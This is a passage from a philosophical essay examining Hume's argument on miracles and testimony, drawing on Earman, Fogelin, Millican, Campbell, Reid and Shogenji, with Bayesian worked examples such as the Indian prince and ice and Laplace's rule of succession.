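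Hume then describes three cases with unusually good witnesses. Tacitus reports that the emperor Vespasian cured a blind man in Alexandria with his spittle and a lame man with a touch of his foot, and that witnesses stood by the story after Vespasian's family had lost the throne and could no longer reward them. In Saragossa, the Cardinal de Retz saw a cathedral doorkeeper with two legs. The townspeople assured him that the man had served for seven years with only one, and had recovered the other by rubbing holy oil on the stump. The third case was more recent and involved many cures reported at the tomb in Paris of the Abbé Pâris, a member of the Jansenist movement in the Catholic Church. Respected witnesses testified to the cures on the spot before honest judges, and the Jesuits, who were learned, hostile and supported by the magistrates, never managed to refute them.

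The Paris reports come close to meeting the standard that Hume said no miracle had met. He answers them by appealing to "the absolute impossibility or miraculous nature of the events", which he thinks any reasonable person will consider a sufficient refutation. None of his four reasons supports that answer. He returns instead to the proof from Part 1 and uses it as if no testimony could outweigh it.

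### Eight days of darkness and the return of a queen

Hume allows that testimony might prove some violations of the usual course of nature, as long as nobody makes them the foundation of a religion. He doubts that history contains any such cases, so he invents two, both dated 1 January 1600.

In the first, darkness covers the whole earth for eight days. Authors in every language agree that it happened, ordinary people still tell the story, and travellers return from abroad with the same account. Hume says that philosophers should accept the darkness as certain and look for its causes.

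In the second, all the historians of England agree that Queen Elizabeth died, that her physicians and the whole court saw her before and after her death, and that Parliament proclaimed her successor. They also agree that after a month in the grave she came back and governed for three more years. Hume says this testimony would surprise him, but he wouldn't have "the least inclination" to believe in the miracle. He would accept the public events and conclude that the queen had only pretended to die.

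Neither story has any religious meaning, so Hume can't be relying on his distrust of religious witnesses. He says he accepts the darkness because many analogies make the decay and dissolution of nature probable. In other words, he gives the darkness a higher prior probability. Earman replies that analogies are easy to find, and asks why near-death experiences and catatonic states shouldn't provide one for a resurrection.

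A better reason for treating the two cases differently is the number of people who would have to be wrong. Anyone who rejects the darkness must suppose that people all over the world invented or imagined the same eight days of it, whereas rejecting the resurrection requires supposing only that the queen never died and that enough doctors and courtiers helped her fake her death. The crowds who watched the funeral and later saw her on the throne could all have told the truth. The agreement of the historians adds little, since they all depend on the same few people for the claim that she was dead. Hume's maxim can therefore support different conclusions in the two cases without any special rule against resurrections.

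Hume goes further than this reasoning allows. He says that the queen's death "neither was, nor possibly could be real", and that he would insist on this even though deceiving the world about such a matter would be almost impossible. The evidence would be stronger if Spanish and French physicians, all hostile to the queen and unknown to each other, had each examined the body and found her dead. A hearer who weighs the improbability of false testimony against the improbability of the event must be ready to change his mind if the testimony becomes strong enough, but Hume seems to rule this out in advance.

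It is also unclear whether the darkness is a miracle. If the philosophers find its natural cause, it was only a marvellous event, and Hume hasn't given an example of a miracle that testimony could prove. Earman counts the darkness as a miracle under Hume's first definition, because the reader is presumably meant to imagine that nothing like it had ever happened before.

### "Can ever" and "has ever"

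Readers have disagreed since Hume's time about what he was trying to show. Price, and later the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, took him to mean that testimony could never justify belief in a miracle. On Broad's account, experience of the laws of nature is uniform, but even good witnesses are sometimes wrong, so the case against a miracle is always stronger than the case for it.

Some of what Hume wrote fits this reading. He rejects the Paris cures as impossible, and he praises the Cardinal de Retz for concluding that a miracle supported by human testimony is "more properly a subject of derision than of argument". In the first edition he wrote that no testimony for any kind of miracle "can ever possibly amount to a Probability", let alone a proof.

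Earman is Hume's harshest modern critic, but he thinks Price and Broad misread Part 1. If testimony for a miracle must always be outweighed, the word "unless" in the maxim has no purpose, and Hume had no need to write a second part twice as long as the first. Hume also supposes in the sixth step that testimony might amount to an entire proof, which Broad's version of the argument excludes.

In the edition of 1768 Hume changed "can ever possibly amount to" to "has ever amounted to". The new wording makes a claim about the testimony people have actually given, so better evidence could overturn it. The timing suggests that Price had persuaded him, since Price had published his criticisms in 1767 and Hume had told him in a letter that they were "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid". But Earman thinks the connection is uncertain, because the first edition already had a footnote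 limiting the claim to miracles that serve as the foundation of a religion. Hume later moved this limitation into the main text.

The revision also left a "can" in place a few lines further on, where Hume denies that human testimony "can have such force as to prove a miracle" on which people could justly base a religion. So neither reading fits the whole of the final text. Hume says that no testimony has been good enough to prove a miracle of any kind, and that none can be good enough to prove one that founds a religion.

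Hume argues for the stricter claim from experience. He says people lie and deceive themselves about religious miracles more than about anything else, so we should form "a general resolution" to pay such reports no attention. A bad record can make it very unlikely that the next report is true, but it can't show that no report could ever be good enough. Hume's reasons support, at most, the conclusion that no testimony for a religious miracle has been sufficient and that none is likely to be.

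### Earman's case against the essay

Earman argues that Hume must choose between two accounts of proof. If uniform experience gives a law of nature a probability of 1, an exception to it has a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise, and physicists have no reason to spend money looking for proton decay. If uniform experience gives a law only a very high probability, evidence can raise the probability of an exception, but miracles no longer differ in kind from marvellous events. Hume accepts that testimony can establish marvellous events, so he would have no reason in principle to deny that it can establish miracles.

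Earman thinks the maxim doesn't help. As he reads it, the hearer compares the probability that the event happened, given the testimony, with the probability that it didn't, given the testimony. The first is greater whenever it is over one half, so the maxim means only that testimony doesn't make a miracle credible unless it makes the miracle more probable than not. Campbell had already called the maxim "a most certain truth", and the least significant that anyone had ever announced so solemnly.

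Earman accepts the remaining advice, which is to demand strong evidence for strange events and to be careful with enthusiastic witnesses, but so did everyone else in the dispute. Peter Annet had written before Hume that an extraordinary history needs more than common proof, and defenders of the resurrection believed they had supplied it. To show that they were wrong, Hume would have had to examine their evidence, but he never discusses the resurrection of Jesus directly.

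Earman compares Hume to a reader who is tired of stories about the Bermuda Triangle and wants one argument to dispose of them all. Larry Kusche instead investigated the disappearances one by one. He found that people on another ship had seen one of the missing vessels sink in a storm, and that in other cases the only mystery was which of several ordinary explanations was right. Earman says Kusche's book was dull and sold far fewer copies than the book that promoted the mystery.

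Distrust of religious witnesses doesn't give Hume the general argument he wanted either. Religious enthusiasts as a group may often be wrong about miracles, but Earman imagines witnesses who think faith shouldn't depend on miracles and are determined to keep false ones out of the record. Their reports might seldom be wrong, and a hearer should judge them by how often people like them have been right. Hume's resolution to ignore all reports of religious miracles would keep him from finding out which kind of witness he had.

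Earman also rejects Hume's answer to Locke's exception. Hume says that an almighty cause doesn't make a miracle "a whit more probable", because we can learn about God only from the usual course of nature. Earman replies that nobody has direct experience of quarks either, yet physicists' hypotheses about them change how probable certain observations are. A believer may use a hypothesis about God in the same way, though he still has to show that it is probable enough to consider.

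Even so, Earman doesn't believe in faith healing or alien abductions, and he quotes with approval Hume's letter to Blair, in which Hume asks whether a man of sense runs after "every silly tale of witches or hobgoblins or fairies" to examine the evidence. Earman shares this attitude but regards it as his own opinion about how people behave in such settings, which only detailed research could confirm. He objects to Hume presenting it as a philosophical result.

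### Fogelin's and Millican's replies

Robert Fogelin, in *A Defense of Hume on Miracles* (2003), replies that critics like Earman attack an argument Hume never made. On his reading, Part 1 is meant to set a standard for testimony, not to refute any miracle. Hume uses the uniform experience behind a law of nature to decide how good the testimony against it must be, and he sets the standard very high. In Part 2 he argues that the testimony for religious miracles has never come close to meeting it. On this account Hume needs no probability of 1, and the darkness can be taken at face value as a case in which imaginary testimony meets the standard.

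Fogelin's reading fits the maxim, the division of the essay and the 1768 wording, but it fits less well with Hume's remarks about the Paris cures and the queen, where he rejects the testimony because of what it reports. On this reading, Hume's thesis isn't a platitude, since many of his opponents accepted the high standard but denied that the Gospels had failed to meet it. However, the thesis then depends on the strength of the survey in Part 2, which is brief and omits the case his opponents cared about most.

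Millican thinks Hume's maxim is wrong, but he defends it against the charge that it is empty. Hume speaks of testimony "considered apart and in itself", which suggests that he wanted to measure how reliable a kind of witness is before looking at what the witness says, and then weigh this against the improbability of the event. This method could give a hearer an answer he didn't already have, so the maxim is not empty. The method gives wrong answers in lotteries and other cases where a report can be false in many different ways, but Millican credits Hume with seeing that a hearer must take into account how rare the reported event is.

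Millican's more serious criticism is that Hume treats a miracle as merely an extremely improbable event. A Christian agrees that the dead stay dead, and needs this to be a law of nature, because otherwise the resurrection of Jesus would show nothing about him. She and Hume disagree about whether God once suspended the law, and the many cases of people staying dead, where nobody claims that God intervened, do little to settle that. J. L. Mackie had argued that the believer faces a double burden, since any evidence that an event would break a law is also evidence that it didn't happen. Millican replies that the believer can draw on separate bodies of evidence, using ordinary experience for the law and witnesses and physical traces for the exception.

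Millican nevertheless thinks that Hume was right to reject miracle reports, mostly for reasons given in Part 2. Over the centuries people have reported huge numbers of miracles for incompatible religions, and not one has clearly survived objective scrutiny where scrutiny was possible. Psychologists have also explained a good deal about why people believe and repeat such stories. Millican thinks we should reject a new report because of this general lack of evidence for supernatural intervention, not because of the particular law that the event would break.

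Millican adapts Hume's story of the darkness to show that the lack of evidence is a fact about the world, not a rule of reasoning. In his version, people in every inhabited country see the stars move to spell out a verse from the Gospel of John in Greek, and ships later bring their separate reports to England. He thinks these reports could prove a miracle, and suspects Hume would have agreed. The religious message would make the reports more credible, because it would give the event an intelligible purpose that no known physical process could explain. Under Hume's general resolution, however, the message would be a reason to ignore the reports.

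## Whether trust in testimony must rest on experience

George Campbell began his *Dissertation on Miracles* (1762) by attacking Hume's premise that a witness deserves belief only because experience has shown witnesses to be reliable. He thought Hume's whole argument rested on this premise.

### Trust before experience

Campbell claims that testimony has a "natural and original influence on belief, antecedent to experience". His evidence is that small children believe whatever people tell them and become more suspicious as they get to know the world. If trust came from experience, he argues, the young would be distrustful and the old credulous. He concludes that experience teaches us when to withhold trust.

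Campbell anticipates the objection that the origin of trust doesn't matter as long as experience decides how much trust is reasonable. He answers that the origin of trust determines who has to give reasons. On Hume's account, the hearer has no reason to believe a witness until experience provides one, whereas Campbell holds that there is a strong presumption in the witness's favour until experience refutes him.

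Campbell admits that he can't justify this presumption, but says that reasons have to stop somewhere. Hume himself held that no argument proves that tomorrow will resemble today, although every argument from experience assumes it. Memory is Campbell's other example. A person's experience consists of general conclusions from facts he remembers, so he couldn't have any experience without first trusting his memory. Experience later corrects some of his memories, but it would be absurd to infer that memory gets all its authority from experience. Campbell thinks the same is true of testimony.

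The comparison with memory only partly succeeds. Someone who distrusted his memory completely would have no experience to reason from, whereas someone who distrusted all testimony would be very ignorant but could still use his own experience to start checking what people told him. He would also have a reason to check, since other people sometimes gain by deceiving him.

Thomas Reid, who taught philosophy in Aberdeen when Campbell was writing, gave a fuller account in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764, included in *The Philosophy of Reid*). He thought God had given people two principles that fit each other. The principle of veracity inclines people to say what they think. Even the greatest liars, Reid says, tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, and they lie only to get something, as people take unpleasant medicine only to get well. The principle of credulity inclines people to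 believe what others tell them.

Reid defends the principle of credulity by imagining people without it. If nature had left hearers evenly balanced between belief and disbelief, nobody would accept a statement without positive evidence, and another person's word would carry no more authority than a dream. Most people couldn't find reasons to believe a thousandth of what they hear. Children would believe nothing, so no one could teach them anything. Reid compares reason to an infant that others must carry before it can walk. People rely on authority at first and later learn to suspect some testimony, but they always need others' help.

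The argument from children is weaker than it looks. A two-year-old has mostly heard people call dogs "dogs" and hot stoves "hot", so almost all the testimony he knows has been true. By Hume's rule, he should trust people, and trust them less once he has caught some of them lying. Credulity that declines with age therefore fits Hume's account about as well as Reid's. To tell the two accounts apart, Reid needs evidence about the child's first beliefs, formed before the child has any experience of testimony.

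Reid has a better argument about those first beliefs. A child learning to speak notices that people have used certain sounds for certain things, and he expects them to continue, although they are free to stop. They haven't promised to continue, and a promise wouldn't help, because he would have to assume that its words had their usual meaning and that the speaker was honest. Reid concludes that children rely on other people's truthfulness before either experience or reasoning could justify doing so.

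This may well be how trust begins. But even if a child has to believe people before he can check what they say, his right to believe them as an adult could still rest on what he has found out since. Reid himself appeals to experience when he says that liars mostly tell the truth. He also claims to know from experience that children always tell the truth until they are old enough to have moral reasons for doing so, but few parents would agree.

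### The circle in Hume's appeal to experience

Campbell's other main objection is about the word "experience". In the part of his book that Earman reprints, he distinguishes personal experience, which a person draws from his own memories, from derived experience, which includes what other people have told him. Hume doesn't say which he means, and Campbell argues that his case fails either way:

1. Hume says that testimony deserves belief only as far as experience supports it.
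2. He also says that uniform experience counts against a resurrection, because nobody has observed one in any age or country.
3. If "experience" means the hearer's own, it covers part of one lifetime and usually a small part of one country. It can't tell him what people elsewhere have or haven't seen.
4. If "experience" means mankind's, the hearer has learned almost all of it from other people.
5. He can use what they told him only if he already has good reason to believe them, but according to step 1 he has no such reason until he has the experience.

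A hearer limited to personal experience would also have to reject a great many truths. Campbell says that such a hearer, if he had never seen a black person, couldn't learn from any number of witnesses that black people exist. Campbell's example reverses the colours in Thomas More's story of the man of India.

Hume needs experience both to show that witnesses are reliable and to establish the law of nature that a miracle would break. Campbell's objection treats these together, but a hearer might take them one at a time. If he could learn from his own experience that people are mostly truthful, he could then believe them when they told him that the dead stay dead. He would be using testimony to establish the law without arguing in a circle.

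Even then, Hume would have trouble calling mankind's experience "uniform". If it reaches the hearer through testimony, it is uniform only when no testimony contradicts it, and Hume himself says that histories are full of miracle stories. Campbell accuses him of begging the question, since he must dismiss those stories before he can call the experience uniform. Hume could have said instead that the testimony is extremely one-sided, because vastly more people have reported deaths with no return to life than have reported resurrections. That would be a good reason to doubt any particular resurrection, but better testimony could outweigh it. It would also fall short of the proof he claimed to have, which was "as entire" as any argument from experience could be.

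### Coady's challenge and the Humean replies

Modern philosophers call the Humean position reductionism. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls global reductionism, a hearer perceives that someone has said something, remembers that people have usually been right in the past, and infers that this statement is probably true too. Gelfert explains that reductionists and their opponents disagree about how and when people can learn from testimony.

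C. A. J. Coady made Campbell's objection central to this debate in 1992. *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs* (Shogenji, 2006) quotes Coady as calling it "absurd" to suppose that individuals have done enough "field-work" to confirm that testimony is generally reliable. Many people have never seen a baby born, and most have never examined the circulation of the blood or made the observations that show that the stars are immensely distant. A hearer who relies on Bill to confirm what Ali said also needs a reason to trust Bill. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady concluded that testimony is a source of knowledge in its own right, in many respects on a par with perception, memory and deduction.

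Reductionists can answer that a hearer doesn't need to check every subject. Defenders of default trust cite a traveller who asks a stranger for directions and follows them, though she knows nothing about him. They take this to show that she needs no evidence of his reliability. But Shogenji points out that she has evidence about people in general if other strangers' directions have worked before.

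A hearer may not need much experience to trust testimony. Suppose she arrives in a new country thinking there is only a 1 in 100 chance that people there give good directions, meaning that they send her down the right road 95% of the time. She thinks there is a 99 in 100 chance that they point at random to one of the four roads out of each square. She asks five people the way to places she can recognize for herself, such as the harbour, and arrives every time. This is about 790 times as likely if people give good directions as if they point at random, so she should now be 89% confident that they give good directions.

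She could extend this method to matters she can't check, much as someone who tests a dictionary on words he knows can reasonably trust it on words he doesn't. This also answers Campbell's argument that if testimony got its authority from experience, it could never outweigh experience, because water can't rise higher than its source. Hume had nonetheless admitted that testimony could establish eight days of darkness against everyone's experience of day and night. But a small amount of experience can show that a source is reliable, and the source can then teach a person far more than he has observed himself.

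However, the sample supports trust in other reports only if it is representative of them. People who give directions rarely gain by lying, and the traveller will soon find out if they lie. A hearer can most easily check reports about ordinary things close to home. A good record on those is weaker evidence that reports of distant and astonishing events are reliable, because mistakes about such events are harder to notice and lies are safer. Personal checks therefore help least with the reports that Hume and Campbell were arguing about.

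Some reductionists appeal to human nature instead, pointing out that liars damage their reputations and most people want to avoid that. Shogenji thinks the same problem arises here, because a hearer has learned most of what he knows about human nature from other people, and his own observations of it may be too few.

Checking whether reports cohere is a more promising way to test them. A man reads in a timetable that the nine o'clock train goes to a certain town, sees on a map that the town is on a river, and hears from a friend that it has a cathedral. He takes the train there and sees a river and a cathedral. He has tested several reports together, even though he used some of them to interpret the others. If timetables, maps and friends had no connection with the truth, trips like this would seldom turn out as expected. The reports must still match something he perceives for himself, because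 stories can also agree when everyone who tells them has read the same book.

Opponents of reductionism also argue, in a way that resembles Reid's point about learning to speak, that a hearer can't even understand testimony without assuming that most of it is true. Shogenji takes an example from Stevenson (1993), in which a listener tries to work out what a foreign speaker means by a sound. In Shogenji's version, the speaker says "amer" when he tastes things that the listener finds bitter. The listener can conclude that the word means "bitter" only if the speaker usually says what he really tastes. It seems that the listener must trust the speaker before he has any testimony to check.

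Shogenji replies that the listener can treat the speaker's truthfulness as a hypothesis, without presuming it, and test it together with his guess about what a word means. Suppose he starts with a probability of 10% that "amer" means "bitter" and, independently, 50% that the speaker is truthful. If both are true, the speaker will say "amer" 90% of the time when he tastes something bitter. If either is false, he will say it only 10% of the time. After hearing the word on two such occasions, the listener should be 82% confident of the meaning and 90% confident that the speaker is truthful.

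Shogenji claims that an ordinary person's perceptions and memories can justify her trust in testimony in general, even if she couldn't work through the inference. If he is right, Coady's dilemma doesn't show that all trust must be basic. His claim is also compatible with much of what Reid says, since a child could trust people by instinct and later have enough evidence to justify that trust.

### Defeating trust in the ambassador

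Campbell uses the story of a ferry to show when a hearer should give up his trust. A man who lives near the river knows that the boat has made two thousand safe crossings. A stranger tells him that he has just seen it wrecked and the passengers swept downstream. Campbell thinks common sense would accept this as probable evidence of the wreck, since a boat can sink after two thousand safe crossings. The man should change his mind if several other people say they saw the boat land, or if he learns that the stranger enjoys frightening people with false news.

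Campbell doubts that the man could weigh the crossings against the stranger's word. He compares Hume to someone who is asked whether seven pounds or eleven pence is more, looks only at the numbers and answers that the pence are more by four. Campbell says that anyone who found a rule for converting different kinds of evidence into a common measure would bring peace to the republic of letters. The odds form of Bayes' theorem is such a rule, although the hearer still has to estimate the figures that go into it.

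The theorem also shows where Campbell goes wrong. In the version that Earman reprints, he says that if a second stranger contradicts the first, the man will think the boat as likely to have sunk as not, because his past experience will by then count for almost nothing. But if the safe crossings make the odds of a wreck 1 to 2,000, and each stranger's word can multiply or divide those odds by 10,000, the first report raises them to 5 to 1 in favour of a wreck and the second returns them to 1 to 2,000. Campbell sees that equal witnesses ought to cancel out in this way, but he says people don't actually think like that, which would mean they are making a mistake.

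On Campbell's view, the king of Siam should start by believing the ambassador. No witness contradicts the man, and the king has heard nothing bad about his character. The only reason for doubt is the strangeness of the story, which Campbell counts as a presumption against a report but one that can "very rarely, if ever" defeat good testimony by itself. On Hume's view, the king first needs evidence that such witnesses are reliable. He may have confirmed what the ambassador told him about cargoes and prices, but he has had little chance to check anything the man said about Holland. The views differ most if the ambassador has just arrived and the king knows nothing about him. Reid would still give him some credit, while Hume would give him only as much as the king's experience of other people supports.

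The stronger this trust is, the more improbable a report must be to defeat it. On the earlier figures, an honest ambassador mentions ice half the time if it exists, and a dishonest one tells the story 1 time in 100. If the king starts out 95% confident that the ambassador is honest, he should still think him more likely honest than not, provided that before the report he gave the existence of ice a probability above 1 in 950. The threshold is 1 in 50 if he starts at 50%, and about 1 in 50,000 if he starts at 99.9%. These results are the same whether he trusts the ambassador by instinct or because he has checked a hundred of his statements.

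Neither Campbell nor Reid gives a starting figure. But Reid says that when witnesses are numerous, disinterested, of good character and unable to collude, their testimony can become so strong that its natural authority is "very inconsiderable" by comparison. So he can't have expected natural trust alone to support every astonishing story. *Refining Reid's principle of credulity* describes such trust as a rule to accept what others assert unless something overrides it. It adds that people learn what overrides the rule, and needn't all learn the same things. A Dutch child and the king of Siam could both follow this rule and disagree about ice, because the king has spent his life among rivers that never froze. They would still have to settle whether the king's experience is a good enough reason to reject the ambassador's word.

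## The Indian prince and the limits of uniform experience

By the time Hume published his essay, defenders of miracles had been using the ice example against sceptics for about twenty years. If uniform experience is enough reason to reject every report of a resurrection, then a man in a hot country seems to have equally good reason to reject every report of ice, and he would be wrong. Millican sees a wider danger that Hume's argument might imply nobody should ever accept testimony about surprising new phenomena, in which case science could not advance.

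### An addition and an afterthought

Hume left the example out of his first edition, which Earman finds surprising because the challenge was obvious and many writers had already made it. In 1749 the clergyman Philip Skelton published *Ophiomaches*, which implicitly criticized this omission. Hume had read Skelton's book in manuscript, and Earman thinks it is hardly a coincidence that an Indian prince appears in Hume's next edition. The Grub Street Project's *Publications of David Hume* lists that edition under 1750, "With additions and corrections".

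Hume evidently wasn't satisfied with his one paragraph on the prince, because he then wrote a further note. It reached the printer too late for its proper place, so it appeared on the last page, with an apology citing his distance from the press. Later editions print it as a footnote. Earman calls the result a mess and can't decide whether it came from haste or deliberate obfuscation.

In the paragraph on the Indian prince, Hume says that the prince "reasoned justly" when he refused to believe the first reports of frost, and that it naturally took very strong testimony to persuade him. Hume adds that these reports were not contrary to the prince's experience, although "they were not conformable to it". In the note, which Earman quotes, Hume says that the people of Sumatra have always seen water stay liquid in their own climate but have never seen it in Muscovy during the winter, so they can't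 reasonably be certain what happens to it there.

The prince was right to doubt the story about ice, but he would have been wrong to be certain that it was false. Hume's difficulty is to find a rule that supports this conclusion without supporting the same one about a report of a resurrection.

### Contrary or not conformable

Locke had used the king of Siam to illustrate a man whose experience was "quite contrary" to what he heard. Hume denies that the prince's experience was contrary, drawing a real distinction between a claim that conflicts with experience and one that merely doesn't conform to it. Suppose a neighbour tells a woman who has rented a flat for three summers that the heating pipes bang in winter. The claim doesn't conform to her experience, but it doesn't conflict with it either, because she has never been there when the heating was on. If she had spent three quiet winters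 there, the claim would conflict with her experience. Likewise, the ambassador's story would conflict with the prince's experience only if he had seen water stay liquid in a hard frost.

According to Earman, many commentators from Campbell onwards have nonetheless thought the distinction sophistical. *The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors* reports the objection of Hume's early critics that miracles are no more contrary to our uniform experience than ice was to the prince's. He had seen a great deal of water and none of it had turned solid, just as we know of a great many deaths and none of the dead has come back. If the prince can say that he has never seen water in a northern winter, a Christian can say that she has never seen the death of a man whom God intended to raise. So described, the resurrection of Jesus isn't contrary to her experience either.

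So Hume needs a reason to let the prince narrow his description by temperature but not let the Christian narrow hers by God's intentions. Whether he has one depends on what he means by "experience".

### Whose experience counts

Hume's paragraph is about the prince's own experience. If personal experience is what matters, the prince and the modern reader are in the same position, since each has a long run of cases without an exception. Hume's rule should then give the prince a proof against ice. Hume can't reply that ice is a miracle in India and an everyday event in Holland, because he rejects Locke's idea that whether something is a miracle depends on who is watching.

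In the note Hume seems to mean the experience of all mankind, and Earman considers this the most straightforward reading. Ice is "extraordinary" for the people of Sumatra, but it isn't miraculous, because other people see it every winter. But a dead man's return to life "has never been observed in any age or country". On this reading, an event is marvellous if people somewhere have met it before, or if it at least breaks no law that human experience supports, and miraculous if it goes against everything that anyone has ever observed.

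Hume applied the same distinction when he wrote history. In his *History of England*, he wrote that historians should reject miracles in all merely human narratives and doubt marvels. When "unquestionable testimony" obliges them to accept something extraordinary, they should accept as little of it as the known facts allow. The distinction is enough to answer some of the jokes critics made about Hume. In 1819 Richard Whately published a satire that questioned whether Napoleon had existed, on the ground that his career was too fantastic to be true. A follower of Hume can reply that the career was marvellous but broke no law of nature.

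But the prince cannot use this boundary, because he can learn what the rest of mankind has seen only from other people, and the report he is judging is part of what they have told him. Earman also shows that the original problem returns if we consider an earlier time. If human beings first lived in the hot climate of Africa, there was a time when nobody had seen ice, and the experience of the whole species was like the prince's. The first traveller to come home and report that water can turn solid would, by Hume's test, have been reporting a miracle, and her neighbours would have had a proof that she was wrong. Human experience was no longer uniform once she had seen ice, but her neighbours could learn this only by believing her. Early humans may in fact have seen hail or mountain snow, but the argument works for any natural event that nobody had yet seen.

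On this reading, the same event can be a miracle for one generation and a marvel for the next, though nature hasn't changed. In the footnote where he defines a miracle, Hume admits that people can't always tell whether an event is contrary to the laws of nature. Millican observes that Hume doesn't go on to ask whether our understanding of those laws might be inadequate, as the prince's was.

### The same circumstances

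Hume's note contains a better answer. It says that freezing isn't contrary to uniform experience "in cases where all the circumstances are the same". Taking water into a cold climate puts nature in a situation that is new to the Indian, which Hume calls "making a new experiment, the consequence of which is always uncertain". This explains why the prince shouldn't have been certain, and it also applies to the early Africans, who had never taken water anywhere cold.

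Earman replies that no two situations are alike in every respect. Tomorrow's river will differ from today's in the date, the positions of the planets and who is standing on the bank. If all the circumstances have to match, past experience never supports any prediction. The natural response is that only relevant circumstances need to match, but nobody can list those in advance. People had to find out that temperature matters to water and the position of Jupiter doesn't. They can then write the conditions into the law, for example that water at ordinary pressure stays liquid above a certain temperature. But Earman asks what, on Hume's account, could justify the improved law except Hume's original rule of inferring a universal conclusion from a uniform run of cases.

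Hume also cannot simply forbid the prince to draw conclusions about temperatures he has never experienced, because anyone who reasons from experience goes beyond what he has observed, if only to another time or place.

John Stuart Mill tried to defend Hume in his *System of Logic*. As Earman explains, Mill takes Hume to mean that frost contradicted no law of causation known to the prince. For Mill, a person can't establish such a law merely by collecting similar cases. He has to use methods such as comparing two situations that differ in a single factor, or changing a factor by degrees to see whether the effect changes with it. The prince had done neither with cold. He had therefore learned no law about cold water from his warm rivers, however many he had seen, and he had no right to reject the story outright. But Mill speaks of a "complete induction" when the evidence from these methods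 is weighty enough, and he says that any alleged fact that contradicts the resulting law is "to be disbelieved totally".

Mill was right that variety matters more than number. The prince would learn much more about Dutch canals from a few jars of water at different temperatures than from ten thousand warm rivers. Earman objects that Mill, like Hume, still ends up with a finite number of observations that no witness can outweigh. Suppose a more scientific prince keeps jars of water in the sun, in a cellar and on a hilltop, at temperatures from 5 to 45 degrees Celsius. The water stays liquid in every jar, whatever the temperature. If he calls his induction complete and totally disbelieves the ambassador, he will be as wrong as the prince who did no experiments, and harder to correct. Mill could say that this induction wasn't complete, because none of the jars was cold enough. But the prince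 can't know that 5 degrees isn't cold enough unless he listens to somebody who has been further north.

### What the prince knew about cooling

Hume also appeals to analogy. In the paragraph he says that frost "bore so little analogy" to the events the prince knew, and in the note he goes further, saying that freezing happens "contrary to the rules of analogy". His reason is that water doesn't thicken steadily as it cools, but passes at the freezing point "in a moment, from the utmost liquidity to perfect hardness". An Indian who had watched water cool from hot to mild would reasonably expect it to stay liquid at lower temperatures too.

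Earman thinks the prince must have known better comparisons than this, unless he was "completely hidebound". Water vapour condenses in India as it does elsewhere, and molten metal solidifies as it cools. Metal is an especially good comparison because a pure metal also solidifies at a definite temperature, so the suddenness that Hume stresses was not new either. Coconut oil, which the prince may have had in his kitchen, is closer still. It hardens at about 24°C, so a jar of clear liquid can become a white solid after a cool night. From such cases he could have guessed that cooling hardens liquids in general, and that water needs more cooling than his country's climate could provide.

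Earman concludes only that the analogy should lead the prince to give ice a prior probability above zero, though not far above zero if the analogy is weak. The prince would then need very strong testimony, as Hume says he would, but testimony could persuade him.

Hume's account of evidence leaves little room for theoretical reasons to believe a generalization. Langtry, in *Hume on Testimony to the Miraculous*, complains that Hume writes as if only observed instances could support one. Langtry says that a prince who had never seen ice or heard a reliable report of it could still have theoretical evidence that water turns solid below 273 kelvin. Chemists rely on similar evidence when they predict the freezing point of a mixture that nobody has made.

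Earman considers, on Hume's behalf, whether analogy could redraw the boundary. Suppose uniform experience makes a law certain only when no analogy favours an exception to it. Hume could then refuse all testimony to a resurrection, or to water turning into wine, and still listen to reports of ice. He could also allow physicists to consider violations of the conservation of energy. Earman admits that the idea has some appeal but doubts that it would yield the proof Hume wanted, because people can find analogies on both sides of any moderately complicated case. His own analogies for a resurrection, near-death experiences and catatonic states, help a believer less than they appear to. A person in a catatonic state only seems dead, so the more often this happens, the more likely it is that the witnesses saw a living man wake up. Molten metal hardening is a better analogy for water freezing, because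 the metal really does change from liquid to solid. Some analogies are therefore much better than others, but a hearer who has to judge their quality is weighing degrees of probability again.

### What a million cases can prove

A long run of cases without an exception must still have some weight as evidence. Price tried to calculate how much in his appendix to Bayes's essay. He imagines a person newly brought into the world who sees the sun, loses it at night and has no idea whether he will see it again. After the first sighting, this person knows only that there is such a thing. Price calculates that after the sun has returned once, the odds are 3 to 1 that its chance of returning on any occasion is at least one half.

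Bayes had supposed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, that the trials don't influence one another, and that before the first trial every value of the chance between 0 and 1 is equally probable. A more general rule follows from this, usually called Laplace's rule of succession after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Earman notes that neither Bayes nor Price derived it. If all n trials so far have conformed to a regularity, then

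P(the next trial conforms) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

P(the next r trials all conform) = (n + 1)/(n + r + 1)

One can see why without calculus. Suppose someone drops a red ball at random on a line from 0 to 1, and its position is the unknown chance. For each trial he drops a white ball, also at random, and the trial conforms if the white ball lands to the left of the red one. The first n trials all conform only if the red ball is the rightmost of n + 1 balls. Each ball is equally likely to be rightmost, so the probability is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the probability that the first n + r trials all conform is 1/(n + r + 1). Dividing this by the first probability gives (n + 1)/(n + r + 1).

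After a single return of the sun, the newcomer should therefore give the next one a probability of 2/3. Price's other example is a solid that shows the same face in a million throws. He says there is "only a probability, not a certainty" that it will show that face again. The probability is very high for the next throw but falls as the prediction covers more throws.

| Further throws | Probability that all of them show the same face, after a million that did |
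|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9999% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 10,000,000 | 9% |

Price concluded that no amount of uniform experience can make it even probable that something will always happen. This is correct on Bayes's assumptions, because the probability of an endless series without an exception is zero, however long the series has already lasted. Earman points out that the same assumptions make it certain that an exception will eventually occur, and Hume calls an exception a miracle when it breaks a law that uniform experience supports.

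Defenders of miracles should not take much comfort from this, because it depends on Bayes's starting assumption. He spread the probability evenly over all values from 0 to 1 for the chance that a case conforms, which left none for a value of exactly 1, as a strict law would require. Earman thinks rationality doesn't oblige anyone to start there, and that it is often useful to start by giving a strict law some probability. If a hearer gives it 1% and spreads the other 99% evenly, as Bayes did, a million conforming cases raise the probability of the strict law to about 99.99%. The probability of an exception in the next million cases is then about 1 in 20,000, compared with about 1 in 2 under Bayes's assumptions, and the probability that the next case is an exception is about 1 in 10 billion, compared with about 1 in a million.

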